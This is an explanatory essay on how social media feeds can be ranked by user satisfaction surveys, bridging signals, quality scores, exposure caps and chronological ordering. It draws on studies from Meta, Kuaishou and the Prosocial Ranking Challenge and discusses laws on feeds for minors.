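Facebook asks some viewers of its short videos, called Reels, to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how the ranking uses these ratings. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the video company Kuaishou asks, "Are you satisfied with this video?"

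Kuaishou shows its question on about 0.5% of views and gets a response less than 2% of the time, so at most one view in 10,000 produces an answer. Someone who watched 300 videos a day would answer about once a month. That is too few answers to rank a feed, so companies train a model to predict how each user would answer for every video and add the prediction to the ranking score.

The rare answers can easily get lost among billions of clicks. Kuaishou's engineers therefore gave them a small part of the model to themselves, and train the whole thing to minimise

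total loss = behaviour loss + λ₁ × survey loss + λ₂ × alignment loss

A loss measures error. The behaviour loss is high when the main model predicts clicks and watch time badly, and the survey loss is high when the separate part puts videos that users have rated in the wrong order. The alignment loss pushes the main model to rank satisfying videos above unsatisfying ones. Raising λ₂ improved the ranking up to a point, then made it worse.

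Both companies report that this did not reduce use. In Meta's test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. In Kuaishou's week-long test, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.5 to 0.9%, depending on the part of the app, and watch time rose by about 0.5%. But companies choose what to launch and publish, so a survey model that made people happier but cut watch time by a tenth might never have been launched or published.

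The predictions are also rough. When Meta's model labels a video a good match, it is right 63.2% of the time, up from 48.3% for the rule it replaced. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of around 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. At that level, videos with predicted scores two standard deviations above average would get actual answers only 0.4 standard deviations above average, so the model's error would be a large part of why they ranked at the top.

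Creators can exploit that error. Suppose the model has learned that people who finish a video are usually satisfied. If creators start promising a surprise that never comes, people will watch to the end and the model will predict that they were satisfied. If the trick cuts the share of satisfied viewers from 70% to 60%, the company needs at least 100 answers to tell the drop from chance, which takes at least a million views at Kuaishou's rate. Retraining on new answers will eventually correct the model, but by then creators may have found another trick.

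The choice of survey question also matters. Workshop participants had often found large differences between asking people whether they like a post and asking whether it is "good for the world". *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, recommends asking people how likely they are to return to the platform for more posts like the one they just saw, because the answers predict next-day visits better than other survey questions do. This makes sense for a company that wants visits, but the more closely a question tracks return visits, the less it can correct a system that already maximises them. For example, a gambler chasing losses could honestly answer "very likely" about a betting video.

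### Quality scores and complaints

A platform can also score the quality of a post, using paid raters or a model trained on their judgements. Cunningham and colleagues describe two cases in which this looked bad at first and good later:

- YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.
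- Facebook removed some of the quality scores from a random group's ranking. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active.

Companies typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before launching it. A company that relied on such a test would probably have kept the tabloid videos and dropped the quality scores.

A quality score is the same for every viewer, which limits how well it can protect any one of them. A well-made video about a day of careful eating could deserve a high score and still be bad for a teenager with an eating disorder.

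Complaints are more personal but rare. On Facebook, people used positive reactions about 200 times as often as negative ones. Even so, when the company trained a model to predict dislikes and used it in ranking, "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8 to 10% and more people said posts were worth their time. Organised groups can abuse such signals by reporting posts they want to bury, so some platforms cap the weight of complaints.

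Complaining doesn't always fix the user's own feed, either. In *Making Sense of Audience Change* (2026), users of the Chinese app Xiaohongshu said they tried to retrain their feeds by pressing "not interested", blocking terms and searching for other topics. Some said they still saw World Cup posts and quarrels they had tried to remove. These are users' impressions and don't establish how the app ranks posts.

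### Approval from people who usually disagree

Surveys are particularly weak in politics because people may ask for more of their own side, as they did in the Twitter audit. Users had rated each tweet only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", so many tweets tied. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that when the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, rather than at random, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side.

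Bridging-based ranking goes further by favouring posts that appeal to people on both sides of a divide. *Bridging Systems* (2023) sets out the idea and several ways of measuring it. One simple version scores each post by the lower of the two sides' approval rates. With invented numbers for the quarrel over a bus lane:

| Post | Supporters who like it | Opponents who like it | Lower of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
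| "Drivers are selfish" | 30% | 2% | 2% |
| "The council hates motorists" | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Journey times before and after the lane opened | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| A cat asleep on a bus | 14% | 11% | 11% |

A feed that ranks by each user's likely response shows supporters the first post and opponents the second. Bridging ranks the cat post first for everyone, followed by the post on journey times. The method can fail because it rewards posts that offend nobody and would bury an accurate report that one side dislikes. Its results also depend on which divide the designers choose. A betting offer might appeal equally to left and right, so bridging that divide might not push it down.

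Twitter's Birdwatch, now called Community Notes, uses bridging to choose which user-written corrections to display under posts. Its algorithm infers each rater's position from past ratings, so nobody has to sort people into camps. *Birdwatch* (2022) reports that the notes selected by the algorithm were more helpful to people of different political affiliations than notes chosen without bridging. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) reports that adding a bridging signal to feeds led to fewer views of low-quality content and fewer user reports of rule-breaking.

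The largest independent test of such ideas is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which ran from September 2024 to February 2025. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. They randomly assigned people to the ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives:

| Alternative | What it did | Effect on affective polarization |
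| --- | --- | --- |
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and lowered insults, outrage and attacks | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | Not significant |
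| Add News | Inserted stories from 95 credible, politically varied outlets | −0.044 SD |

Together, the five reduced polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100, partly because they felt less warmly toward their own.

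The evidence for this effect is moderate. All five estimates point the same way, and the researchers had announced in advance that they would pool them. But polarization was one of ten main outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

Diverse Approval comes closest to the bus-lane example, but it did not clearly reduce polarization by itself. It used a language model's guesses about what an average Republican and an average Democrat would find valuable instead of measuring people's approval, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of ranking by real cross-party likes.

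The alternatives had small, mixed effects on use. They cut active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but raised it by 0.32 on X, where only Diverse Approval reduced it. The increase suggests that X could have made its feed slightly less polarizing while also increasing use. Participants also reported somewhat worse experiences, mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which put posts from accounts they didn't follow into their feeds.

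Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because the extension couldn't change phone apps and people writing posts had no reason to change what they wrote. That is plausible given how publishers and political parties responded to Facebook's 2018 change, but creators might also learn to imitate compassion.

### Protecting the people most at risk

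None of these changes is aimed at susceptible users. One way to protect them is to limit what the system can learn about them, but removing a trait from its inputs does little if users' behaviour still reveals it, as happened with gender in Facebook's restricted audience tool. Shortening the history a feed can use might do more. A feed that kept no history between sessions would have to identify someone chasing gambling losses afresh each time, though it would also lose its record of harmless interests such as chess.

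Another approach is to give special protection to listed groups, such as minors or people with a psychiatric diagnosis. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), which concerns humanlike AI systems, argues that such lists can never be complete. Someone may become vulnerable within a few months, after a divorce or a lost job. Labels can stigmatise people, and users learn which disclosures bring restrictions and stop making them.

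A platform can cap repeated exposure without identifying which users are susceptible. Suppose 98% of users see two dieting videos a day and 2% see sixty. A limit of ten a day for everyone changes nothing for the 98% and cuts the others' exposure by five sixths. The lost views come almost entirely from the part of the feed most likely to do harm. A cap still needs software that recognises dieting videos, and creators can relabel them as cookery or fitness. A cap on grief videos would also restrict people who find them comforting. TikTok already has rules for spacing out sensitive content, but the European Commission considers them ineffective, so the design of a cap matters.

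Companies can also change which users they measure. Suppose a new ranking raises satisfaction by 1 point for 98% of users and lowers it by 20 points for the other 2%. The average rises by 0.58 points, so a company that judges by the average launches it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, staff at several platforms frequently saw ranking changes affect countries, age groups, and heavy and light users very differently. Others thought most changes had similar proportional effects on everyone. Even if they are right, a proportional increase in harmful content adds the most for the people who already see the most of it.

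A company has to define the 2% before the test, because if it picks out the people with the worst answers afterward, it will find an unhappy 2% even when the change harmed nobody. It could define the group, for instance, by how much of a certain kind of content people were already seeing, and then compare those who got the new ranking with those who didn't. Researchers at YouTube did something similar when they worked on reducing "unhealthy" content for the 5% of users most exposed to it, instead of for the average user.

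A large platform could easily run such a check. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 50% in the share of satisfied users, a company needs about 90 answers from the affected group under each ranking. If the group makes up 2% of those who answer, the company needs 4,500 total answers under each ranking, which takes 225,000 survey prompts at a 2% response rate. It would need many more to detect a smaller harm, or harm to a group that it can't define in advance.

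*Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) notes that European rules already require very large platforms to test their assumptions about risk with the groups most affected, and that auditors' samples should allow proper analysis of concerns about minors and vulnerable groups.

A company could also penalise the system for changing people's tastes, but Ashton and Franklin object that existing versions ignore which changes users want.

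### What it takes to steer a feed

Users can retrain a feed themselves by refusing content that tempts them, but in Shirali's model, with preferred content worth 10 and tempting content worth 8, this pays only for those who look more than five steps ahead. The reason is simple when one refusal is enough to change the feed. Giving in is worth 8 at every step. Refusing is worth nothing now and 10 at every later step. If γ is the weight the user gives each step relative to the one before, refusing is better when

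10γ / (1 − γ) > 8 / (1 − γ)

or when γ is above 0.8, which corresponds to a horizon of five steps.

A button that signals disinterest shortens this horizon, even though pressing it takes a little effort. The user can press it and still watch some of the tempting content, provided that content earns the platform less viewing time than the content they prefer. The button helps less when the tempting content holds people longer. If the effort is set at 0.5 and the tempting content holds people twice as long as the other kind, the necessary horizon falls from 5 steps to 3.25. If it holds them ten times as long, the horizon falls only to 4.85, because the user has to refuse at least nine items in ten.

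The model assumes that users know what is good for them and that the platform works out their strategy and responds to it. The Xiaohongshu users' complaints suggest that pressing the button can achieve less in practice.

Most people don't use controls. At most of the platforms in the workshop, no more than a few percent of users changed anything beyond whom they followed. According to Meta documents from a court case, only 0.72% of people chose to hide like counts when they had to switch the setting on, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. At those rates, an optional setting would protect about 43,000 of the 6 million susceptible users in the earlier example, while a default would protect 2.1 million. This assumes they behave like everyone else, and people with weak impulse control may be less likely to change a setting. One platform increased the use of controls as much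 as tenfold by making them easier to find.

### Chronological feeds and limits for minors

Sorting posts by date removes learned ranking altogether, but people use the platform considerably less. When Facebook tried a partly chronological feed in 2018, time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling. Twitter users whom the company had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day than others. Their feeds also had a roughly 8% higher rate of "marginally abusive" posts, because the ranked feed included some quality filters. For someone who can't stop scrolling, using the app less may be the main benefit.

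Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one way of ordering content that doesn't rely on profiling the user. This option must be available to both adults and children, but users have to choose it.

Laws for minors go further. California's SB 976, passed in 2024, bars platforms from giving children personalised "addictive feeds" without a parent's consent. A federal appeals court let most of it stand in September 2025. New York passed a similar law in 2024 but left the detailed rules to its attorney general. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required large platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. Court cases have also led to a limit on minors' time on Meta's apps in New Mexico and a promise from Meta to give teenagers the option of a chronological feed.

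Limiting time and changing the feed protect different teenagers. Suppose an unhappy teenager spends five hours a day on an app and sees 300 posts, 27 of them about body image. A three-hour limit would reduce the 27 to about 16, whether the app recommended the posts or the teenager searched for them. A chronological feed could reduce them to 9, but only if the ranking had added the other 18. The time limit would also remove about 109 posts on other subjects, including posts from friends.

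An alternative feed will probably reach few teenagers unless it is the default. According to Meta's own documents from 2022, young users rarely change their settings, and some found adjusting notifications overwhelming. Defaults for minors work only if the platform knows who is a minor, and a child who gives a false age gets the adult feed. From 1 January 2027, SB 976 requires platforms in California to reasonably determine that a user is not a minor before showing a personalised feed without parental consent. Stricter age checks would protect more children but would also require many adults to prove their age.
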